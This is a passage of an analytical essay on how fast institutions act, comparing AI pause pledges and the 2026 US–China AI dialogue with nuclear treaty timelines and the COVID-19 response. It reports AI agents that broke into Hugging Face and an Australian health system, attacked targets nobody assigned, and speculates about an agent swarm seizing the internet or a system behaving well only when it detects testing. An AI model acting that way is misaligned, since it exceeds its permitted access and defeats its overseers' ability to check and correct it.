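But at most one developer can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, only the leader would pause, and in a close race nobody would. Each company's policy would be sensible given what the others were doing, but together the policies would lead to the same coordination failure as when the two developers both skip their tests. The original pledge was valuable because it applied in a close race, which is also when keeping it would have hurt Anthropic most.

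Anthropic changed its pledge without needing anyone else's consent, while the EU needed eight months just to postpone some of the AI Act's duties. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general fall between these two cases, because they give people outside the company a say in whether the safety committee keeps its role. An advance commitment that one company can cancel may still speed up its response to an accident, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule might. But such a commitment gives rivals much less reason to hold back, since they cannot count on it lasting.

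A developer could instead promise to pause if its main competitors did the same. That condition would still work in a close race, but each company would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. Competitors could not have confirmed OpenAI's 2026 pauses from its public statements, which left out when the first pause began and reported the end of the second 22 days late.

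## Nuclear treaties and the US–China talks on AI

Governments that limit weapons by treaty need a way to confirm that the others have stopped, which OpenAI's competitors lacked during its pauses. Negotiators call this verification, and it has often determined how long nuclear treaties take to negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed for almost five years to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. They then agreed on a partial ban in ten days, once they left out the tests that were hardest to detect from abroad.

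### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The test-ban talks opened in Geneva in October 1958, according to a chronology in Time. The three governments, then the only nuclear powers, also stopped testing, and none held a full-scale test for nearly three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Because the moratorium had no treaty or inspectors, it began within about ten weeks of President Eisenhower's offer. It ended just as easily when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

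A permanent ban was harder because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory. Soviet leaders suspected that inspectors would be spies, and wanted to agree on the treaty before discussing how to check compliance. The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, resumed the next spring and soon stalled again.

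By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Suppose instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. If one of the tremors was a secret test, three inspections would find it 4% of the time and seven would find it 10% of the time. If ten were secret tests, three inspections would find at least one 37% of the time and seven would do so 68% of the time. Seven inspections would therefore have been much better at exposing a long series of tests, but even seven were unlikely to catch an isolated one. Whether each leader could defend the number at home probably mattered as much as what the inspectors would have found.

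Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own instruments, so these did not raise this problem. The United States had proposed banning atmospheric tests first in February 1960, and the Soviet Union had refused. In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a complete draft covering all three environments, which the Soviet Union also refused. The Soviet Union accepted the treaty's central idea more than three years after it was first proposed, and 11 months after receiving a usable text.

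The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 helped to change this, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation calls it an impetus for the treaty. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev later praised this speech to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, according to the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note*. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev said on 2 July that a limited ban was feasible because it would avoid the question of inspections. His worsening quarrel with China may have given him another reason to settle with the West.

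When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing and said their governments would accept the three-environment ban without inspections. The negotiators agreed on a text on 25 July, ministers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. ADST (2016), an oral-history project of American diplomats, attributes the short final round to the nearly ten years of deliberations before it. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives more weight to the decision to leave out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. Both explanations fit the dates, but the second better explains why the same governments had not settled in 1962, when they already had a draft and most of the same experience.

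The partial ban reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the ban made underground tests routine, which helped the superpowers keep developing weapons. France and China did not join, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Diplomats did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

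### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 4 December 1961, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nobody put forward a complete treaty until 44 months later, when the United States published a draft in August 1965. The Soviet Union published a competing draft the following month.

The United States and the Soviet Union mainly disagreed over a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, in which West Germany would have taken part. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed this. After the United States let the plan drop, negotiators from the two countries settled the treaty's two central promises within a few months in late 1966: countries with nuclear weapons would not hand them to others, and countries without them would not acquire any.

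Disagreement over inspections delayed the rest of the negotiations. In August 1967, the American and Soviet governments presented identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank. Several West European countries already had a joint inspection body, Euratom, and did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, to replace it. The Americans and Soviets filled in the article in January 1968. Meanwhile, the countries forgoing nuclear weapons demanded concessions in return, including access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

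The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force 20 months later, on 5 March 1970. It first had to be ratified by its three sponsors (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and 40 other countries. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the US Senate's vote until March 1969. After the treaty entered into force, most members still had about two years to arrange their inspections with the IAEA.

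China became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon while diplomats were still negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty accepted this by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967. It came too late to keep China from getting the bomb, but early enough to affect many countries that were still deciding whether to build one. The response window for a treaty with many members can therefore close for one country while it remains open for others.

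### The notification convention after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. On 5 May, the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a treaty requiring governments to report such accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, backed international rules on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion.

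Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished a draft 25 days later, on 15 August. An IAEA conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October. Apart from the drafting, most of those five months went on arranging the experts' meeting and waiting for the conference.

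The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led to calls for a binding agreement, but governments had agreed only to voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1985. The experts could turn these guidelines into binding duties. A government must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and keep a contact point available at all hours.

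Countries could accept these duties without closing a reactor or admitting inspectors, and accidents with nuclear weapons were exempt from the compulsory rules. The convention also needed only three members to enter into force, so it did not have to wait for the United States, which ratified it in 1988. It entered into force after a month partly because the drafters required so little.

Governments can also ignore a duty that nobody enforces. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible, and no government reported an accident. Other countries could detect the release without the convention, but they needed the responsible government to explain what had happened.

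### How little of the time went on drafting

The table divides each case at the point where the main governments accepted the basic bargain. Identifying that point requires judgement, especially for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Agreement | Waiting for political will | Writing and adopting the text | From signature or adoption to force | Total | Doublings at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
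| Partial Test Ban Treaty, from October 1958 | 56 months | 5 weeks, including 10 days of talks | 9 weeks | 59 months | About 15 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from December 1961 | About 5 years | 18 months | 20 months | 99 months | About 25 |
| Early Notification Convention, from April 1986 | 18 days | 19 weeks, including 25 days of drafting | 1 month | 6 months | 1.5 |

In the two slow cases, governments spent most of their time disagreeing. Better translators or an AI system that drafted clauses in seconds would have saved them weeks at most. They needed time for a leader to change his mind or for Washington to drop the NATO fleet. This supports the lag argument, just as the delay in Congress does.

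A shock can bring the change forward, but not by a predictable amount. Gorbachev backed new rules on reporting accidents within three weeks of Chernobyl, whereas nine months passed between the Cuban crisis and the test ban agreement in Moscow. The earlier accident at Three Mile Island had led only to guidelines. The size of the shock may explain part of the difference, but what governments had to promise matters too. They could agree to report a future reactor accident without giving up a weapon or trusting an enemy.

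Having few parties helped in Moscow, where only three governments had to agree. The number of parties mattered less in Vienna, where dozens of governments accepted a convention that demanded little of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had many parties, imposed demanding duties and needed inspections. The two fast agreements, in Moscow and Vienna, avoided foreign inspectors, and much of the text they needed already existed before governments had the political will to agree.

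### A dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as establishing a forum for talks without producing a concrete agreement. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue. At one doubling every four months, that gap would contain at least six doublings.

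| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | First government talks on AI |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to hold a new dialogue |
| 20–23 September 2026 | Trade negotiators hold its first session in the United States |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips |
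| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November 2026 | Planned date of the next session |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |

The two governments' September announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" in both places. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference probably doesn't change which systems the talks cover. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use his term (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's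 wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

China's commerce ministry added that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first. The commerce ministry's version is more likely to be right, because the White House also called the November meeting the "next exchange".

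Placing AI under the trade talks gave it senior negotiators who already met regularly, but it also made the dialogue easier to disrupt. US–China talks on AI could collapse over tariffs or chips, as the test-ban talks did over a spy plane. They have survived one such dispute so far, when the leaders met three days after the new American chip rules and still discussed AI. But the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

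It is not clear whether the November session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report published that month before the session was due, said that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and had discussed the agenda and participants in several preparatory rounds.

### What followed the midterms

No wider agreement immediately followed the November midterm elections, in which Trump's Republicans lost ground. The main new result reported from Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders thought humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

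Those two phrases describe different limits. A drone that chose its own target in a minor raid would break the first, but perhaps not the second. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either limit would go further. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

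Trump's statements make a broader treaty hard to predict. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may distinguish a deal between two leaders from rules made by an international body. China would prefer to give the United Nations a central role, which would bring in many more parties.

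On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Nobody has announced a draft agreement on these topics. The agenda for the December meeting in Miami already includes tariff cuts and the trade truce.

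### What the channel still needs

The incident channel has several of the features that made the nuclear agreements fast.

| Feature | Test ban, July 1963 | Notification convention, 1986 | US–China incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Cuban Missile Crisis | Chernobyl | Escapes by AI agents, though the leaders had agreed to talk before the July attack |
| Text already prepared | Draft of August 1962 | Voluntary guidelines of 1985 | No published definition of an incident |
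| Parties | Three | Dozens, with three enough to start | Two |
| Duty | Stop tests in three environments | Report accidents that could affect other countries | Apparently to warn of serious incidents |
| Verification | Each side's own instruments | None, but others could detect radiation | None announced |

The leaders agreed on the channel four months after they decided to hold a dialogue, or about one doubling period, but they had not yet told the public how it would work. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, who would staff it and what would happen after an alert still had not been announced, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

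The two countries would need to define which AI incidents require a warning. If the definition included every loss of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Washington would have had to send Beijing more than 80 warnings. It might not have had to send any under a rule like the nuclear convention's, which covers only incidents that could harm the other country. The known victims included an American platform and Australia's health insurance system, and Australia would not have received a warning through a channel limited to the United States and China.

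A quick warning might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, provided that somebody answers and believes it. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China, a newsletter, fears that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The two defence ministries had a telephone link but lacked a habit of using it in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

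Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* therefore recommends regular exchanges when there is no emergency. The channel would be voluntary and cover only shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. Attacks that one government attributes to the other would be handled elsewhere. This division is sensible, but officials may not yet know which kind of incident they are discussing. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

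Someone must also be able to act on a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" if their governments lack agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. In this case, the leaders showed political will relatively quickly, but the practical details lagged.

### Do nuclear analogies mislead?

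Critics of these comparisons point out that private companies build most advanced AI, while governments controlled nuclear weapons. They add that AI developers are spread across many places and that software is easier to hide than an explosion. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty limiting AI development could be reached as quickly as the partial test ban.

Private ownership is the least serious of these obstacles to a notification agreement. Private utilities owned most American reactors in 1986, but federal rules already required operators to report a declared emergency within an hour. Washington could promise to notify other governments because it had a legal right to the facts. No comparable federal law covers frontier AI, and the developers' accord with the White House is voluntary. A hotline message might take a minute, but faster diplomacy would not have shortened the 44 or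 more days OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach in Australia.

The spread of AI is a harder problem because anyone with enough computers can run a model whose weights are public, and the US and Chinese governments may not know what they are doing with it. A bilateral agreement could still cover the large developers in both countries, which train most of the leading models. But it would leave out some dangerous users, just as the test ban did not cover France and China.

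The hardest part of a pause would be verifying it. A satellite can show a large data centre, and the centre's electricity use can show that its chips are busy, but neither reveals whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two governments could imitate the negotiators of 1963 by limiting only what they can see, such as new data centres above a certain size. Developers might then train on smaller sites or find ways to get more from existing chips, just as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground. A stricter pause would probably require inspectors, monitoring equipment or access to company records, each of which could expose commercial and military secrets.

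Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that the dialogue might eventually cover red lines and restrictions on releases, but only after the two governments have gradually built trust. That order would suit a slow takeoff much better than a fast one. If the takeoff begins before they trust each other, they will not yet have agreed on the limits that matter most.

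Defenders of a narrow agreement reply that notification needs little verification. A false alarm is embarrassing but usually does little harm, and if a government breaks its promise to give warning, the other side is no worse off than if there had been no promise. This is a good argument for making such an agreement now. But in the formula used earlier, *p × D*, leaving out difficult duties lowers both the probability of failing to agree, *p*, and the benefit of agreeing, *D*. The benefit is smaller because a warning might stop two governments from misreading an accident but would not stop two developers from racing.

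Notification could still speed up later limits by giving both governments shared definitions, tested contacts and some evidence of whether the other side reports honestly. Officials could draft the definitions and even a conditional pause before their leaders were ready to sign. The Chernobyl convention entered into force 184 days after the explosion, which would be too long for a three-month window. If governments had already agreed on a text and could have adopted it as soon as Gorbachev gave his support, the remaining steps would have taken 49 days.

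## Governments in the first year of COVID-19

Governments wrote their rules on reporting nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl. By contrast, when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, binding rules on reporting outbreaks had been in force for 12 years, and experts had warned of such a virus since the SARS epidemic of 2003. Governments therefore knew the type of danger in advance, but they had far less time to act than any treaty negotiator because infections doubled every few days.

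| Date | Days since first report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| 11 January 2020 | 11 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome |
| 23 January | 23 | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 2 February | 33 | The United States bars most foreigners who have recently been in China |
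| 9 March | 69 | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | 71 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 13 March | 73 | The United States declares a national emergency |
| 24 March | 84 | England's lockdown begins, and India announces one |
| 27 March | 87 | President Trump signs the CARES Act, an economic rescue worth about $2.2 trillion |
| 2 December | 337 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
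| 11 December | 346 | The United States authorises the same vaccine |

Within a day of Wuhan's health authorities alerting local hospitals, WHO had heard about the cases by three separate routes, and it notified all governments on 5 January. It took longer to declare an emergency. WHO's emergency committee split evenly on 23 January, and several members wanted more information because the rules allowed no warning short of a full emergency, according to WHO (2020). The committee agreed a week later that the outbreak was an emergency, by which time 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases.

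The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January. It also found that the international health rules, which governments had revised after SARS, constrained rapid action by requiring confidentiality and verification. An advance commitment can slow a response if its threshold is too high. In this case, though, declaring the emergency a week earlier might have changed little, because most governments did not act on the declaration when it came.

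### Three days to double

In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) measured how fast the virus spread in Europe before governments imposed strong restrictions. They fitted exponential curves to each country's daily confirmed cases and found that cases doubled about every three days on average, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. Italian hospital admissions grew at least as fast, so wider testing cannot explain the rise.

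Many early studies had suggested a slower spread. A review, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, found 11 estimates of the doubling time, ranging from 2.3 to 7.4 days. Over 30 days, infections that double every three days grow about 1,000-fold, while those that double every seven days grow about 20-fold.

Governments also saw the results of their decisions late, because infected people took time to fall ill and get tested. On 13 March, Britain told people with symptoms to isolate. Pellis and colleagues show that confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine more days, rising roughly eightfold. A government that waited to see whether a mild measure worked before trying a stronger one could face eight times as many cases by the time it found out.

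Many governments acted only when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, 41 days after it had declared an emergency. That is nearly 14 doublings at the virus's European pace. If AI capability doubles every four months, 14 doublings would take more than four and a half years, slightly longer than the EU took to go from proposing its AI Act to imposing the first duties on general-purpose models. Measured in doublings, governments were about as slow with the virus as the EU was with AI. The comparison is rough, since the virus did not spread at the European pace everywhere, but it shows that an institution can act within weeks and still be very late.

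### What a week of delay cost

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, tried to estimate how many lives earlier action would have saved, using a model of 3,142 American counties and the people travelling between them. They fitted the model to the cases and deaths reported from 21 February to 3 May to estimate how quickly transmission had fallen in each place after 15 March, when restrictions were spreading across the country. They then reran the model with the same fall beginning one or two weeks earlier.

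| Start of restrictions | US deaths avoided by 3 May | Deaths avoided in the New York metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | About 35,000 (54%) | About 18,500 (86%) |
| Two weeks earlier | About 58,000 (89%) | About 21,300 (98%) |

These figures come from the version Pei and colleagues released before peer review. Their 95% range for the one-week case is about 28,000 to 42,000 deaths nationally. The size of the effect is not surprising. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so restrictions that start a week earlier begin with 80% fewer infections.

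The most doubtful assumption is that Americans would have changed their behaviour just as much in early March as they did in the middle of the month. Many stayed at home because they had seen reports of overwhelmed hospitals, and a week earlier they would have seen fewer. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real governments have to deal with uncertainty, logistics and economic worries. Their count also stops on 3 May, so it does not show how many of the people saved would have died in a later wave.

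Research on England supports the same conclusion. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that acting a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%. Ireland (2025) reports in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* that the country's public inquiry estimated that a week's delay led to about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. All such estimates depend on assumptions about compliance, so their agreement does not settle how far people would have complied. But the lost week would still have mattered unless people had complied far less in early March.

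Each week of delay reduced the number of deaths a given measure could prevent and pushed governments towards harsher measures. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid Inquiry accepts that lockdowns saved lives but says they became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do beforehand.

### Slow to heed warnings, quick to respond to harm

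On 4 February 2020, when there were only 176 cases outside China, WHO's director-general told governments that they had "a window of opportunity". Most governments did little with it. The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month". It says governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. Many acted only when the virus was widespread at home or their hospitals were starting to fill.

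Governments had treated earlier warnings in much the same way. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, 11 high-level panels and commissions had published 16 reports on how to prepare, but governments had never carried out most of the recommendations. In 2016, one commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide. The Independent Panel expected COVID-19 to cost $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021, enough to pay for that proposal for more than 2,000 years.

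The American travel ban is a partial exception. It took effect three days after WHO's declaration, under an existing immigration law, and mainly restricted foreigners. Measures that would have burdened Americans more came later, and the country's laboratories had no reliable test for much of February.

Congress moved quickly once the harm was obvious. Senate Republicans introduced their rescue bill on 19 March, and the Senate passed an expanded version by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March. The next day, the government reported that about 3.3 million people had applied for unemployment benefits in a single week. The bill became law as the CARES Act on 27 March. It gave most adults up to $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and funded loans to small businesses. The tax agency, state benefit offices and banks could distribute the money, so Congress did not have to create new institutions.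 Almost everyone in Congress also agreed that the government should spend the money, whereas members still disagree about what a frontier AI law should do.

Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced England's lockdown on 23 March, and ministers put binding rules into force three days later under a 1984 public health law. They could have used the same law in February. Having this power let them act quickly once they had decided on a lockdown, but it did not lead them to decide sooner.

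Vaccine developers gained the most from preparation. Moderna gave a volunteer the first trial dose of its vaccine 65 days after scientists published the genome. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than 11 months after publication, while the previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. Several things were already in place:

- Researchers had worked for years on mRNA vaccines, which they can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions, and had learned from SARS and MERS (another coronavirus disease) which viral protein to target.
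- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund founded in 2017, was already paying for vaccine research.
- Since 2004, American regulators had been able to authorise an unlicensed medicine in an emergency.

Governments then paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators still waited for trials with tens of thousands of people. Companies saved time mainly by doing steps in parallel that they would usually have done in sequence, at the risk of throwing away millions of useless doses.

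Governments failed to cooperate even though the science moved quickly. By April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. A year later, rich countries had secured enough vaccine to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a dose. The Independent Panel warned that unchecked spread could produce variants that existing vaccines could not control. Rich countries were therefore also risking their own safety, so this was a coordination failure as well as an injustice.

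### What the early movers had in place

The Independent Panel reviewed 28 national responses and found that countries that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to contain the virus aggressively, and most coordinated their responses centrally.

Many Asian governments had built such structures because of SARS. Taiwan set up a health command centre after that epidemic, and its officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. After a MERS outbreak in 2015 killed 38 people and cost billions of dollars, South Korea created a fast procedure for approving tests in an emergency. It approved its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, five days after WHO's declaration.

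Previous experience helped, but some governments acted early without it. SARS barely reached New Zealand, yet the country locked down in late March, before anyone there had died of COVID-19. Its remoteness helped, as did having seen Italy's outbreak. India announced its lockdown with 434 known cases and no deaths, and South Africa's began with 927 cases and no deaths, according to Pellis and colleagues. Italy had recorded 7,375 cases and 366 deaths when it took the same step. But an early lockdown mostly delays the outbreak, and India suffered a catastrophic wave in spring 2021.

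Measures of readiness did not reliably predict which countries would do well. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of countries' preparedness, but scored zero for public confidence in government. The Independent Panel found that such rankings gave too little weight to political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt. It recommended regular drills and immediate fixes for any problems they reveal. Governments preparing for an AI emergency could make the same mistake if they judge developers and agencies by their written plans.

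### Krakovna and Shah on a gradual takeoff

People often regard a slow AI takeoff as safer than a fast one because it would give institutions time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and that most wasted them.

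Governments had experience of SARS but did not apply it well to a virus that people could pass on before they had symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning from China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March, many people dismissed the virus as "just like the flu". Calling for early action looked like panic, while dismissing the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI. She called her argument fairly speculative, but concluded that unless institutions improve, a gradual takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

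Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, gave three reasons to expect better:

1. The pandemic raised many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the underlying causes of misaligned AI would stay much the same as systems became more powerful.
2. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be ample in a gradual takeoff, where they would have years.
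3. Developers can learn from failures in weaker AI systems and prevent the same failures in stronger ones, whereas governments in 2020 were trying to contain something that had already escaped.

Shah partly withdrew the first point after another commenter replied that governments had failed even at familiar problems. He also conceded that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes institutions decide quickly. He was still willing to argue that extinction was less than 80% likely in a gradual takeoff, and probably less than 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

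Another commenter thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a gradual one, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a gradual takeoff everyone would see AI transforming the economy. Krakovna answered that people could see AI's effects without expecting much more powerful AI. She suggested that if every home had a robot, some people would worry more, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

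### How far the comparison holds

Shah's figure of two months measures how long governments took to respond once the outbreak was under way. Krakovna replied that the response during 2020 is better evidence about a takeoff lasting months, while the state of readiness before 2020 is better evidence about a gradual one. Governments had 16 years between SARS and COVID-19, and most did not prepare adequately. The extra time did not help them much, which counts against Shah's second point.

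Several of the governments that SARS or MERS had hit hardest learned from those outbreaks and acted on COVID-19 within days or weeks, so Krakovna's claim that institutions failed to learn from SARS is too general. They seem to have learned because they had suffered the harm themselves, while the United States and most of Europe had mainly read about it. This gives Shah's third point some support. If less capable AI systems cause serious but survivable accidents, the countries affected may prepare properly for worse ones.

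Those accidents would also have to resemble what comes later. People with SARS were most infectious when they were most ill, so screening and isolation worked well. The same methods missed people who had COVID-19 without symptoms. An AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pose a similar problem for developers whose safeguards had caught only obvious misbehaviour.

Governments can also count infections much more easily than dangerous behaviour by AI. Within weeks they had daily figures for COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths, which rose until few people could deny the trend. OpenAI, by contrast, took at least 44 days to learn that its agents had accessed an Australian government system. AI benchmark scores can be tracked too, but nobody can say which score would indicate danger.

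No company's business depended on spreading the virus, either. Airlines and restaurants lobbied against restrictions, but they would have welcomed the virus's disappearance. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell the technology that regulators might want to restrict, and millions of their customers find it useful. A government that wants to stop AI development therefore has to give up benefits that voters can see in order to avoid a harm that they may not see.

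In other respects, AI is easier to control than the virus was. A few companies build the most capable models, and the Commerce Department made one of them withdraw two models in an evening. AI capability also doubles only every four months, while infections in Europe doubled about 40 times as fast. These advantages would shrink in a fast takeoff, or if anyone could download the most dangerous models.

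Governments also had several chances to respond to the virus. Krakovna noted that Britain had delayed restrictions on the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. She thought governments had generally reacted faster to the later Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice. But governments got that practice because their institutions survived waves that killed millions of people. If the first clear sign of danger from AI were a system that humans could no longer switch off, governments would not get another chance to respond.

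## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development

In the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI began to call for slowing the technology until institutions could keep up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He proposed legislation as the remedy in June, and by September he also wanted AI companies to slow down.

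### A letter, an essay and a paper

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

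The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not ask anyone to change pace yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. This wording probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign, but it left open what the tools would be and who would decide to use them.

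Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

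Amodei did not propose to halt training. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

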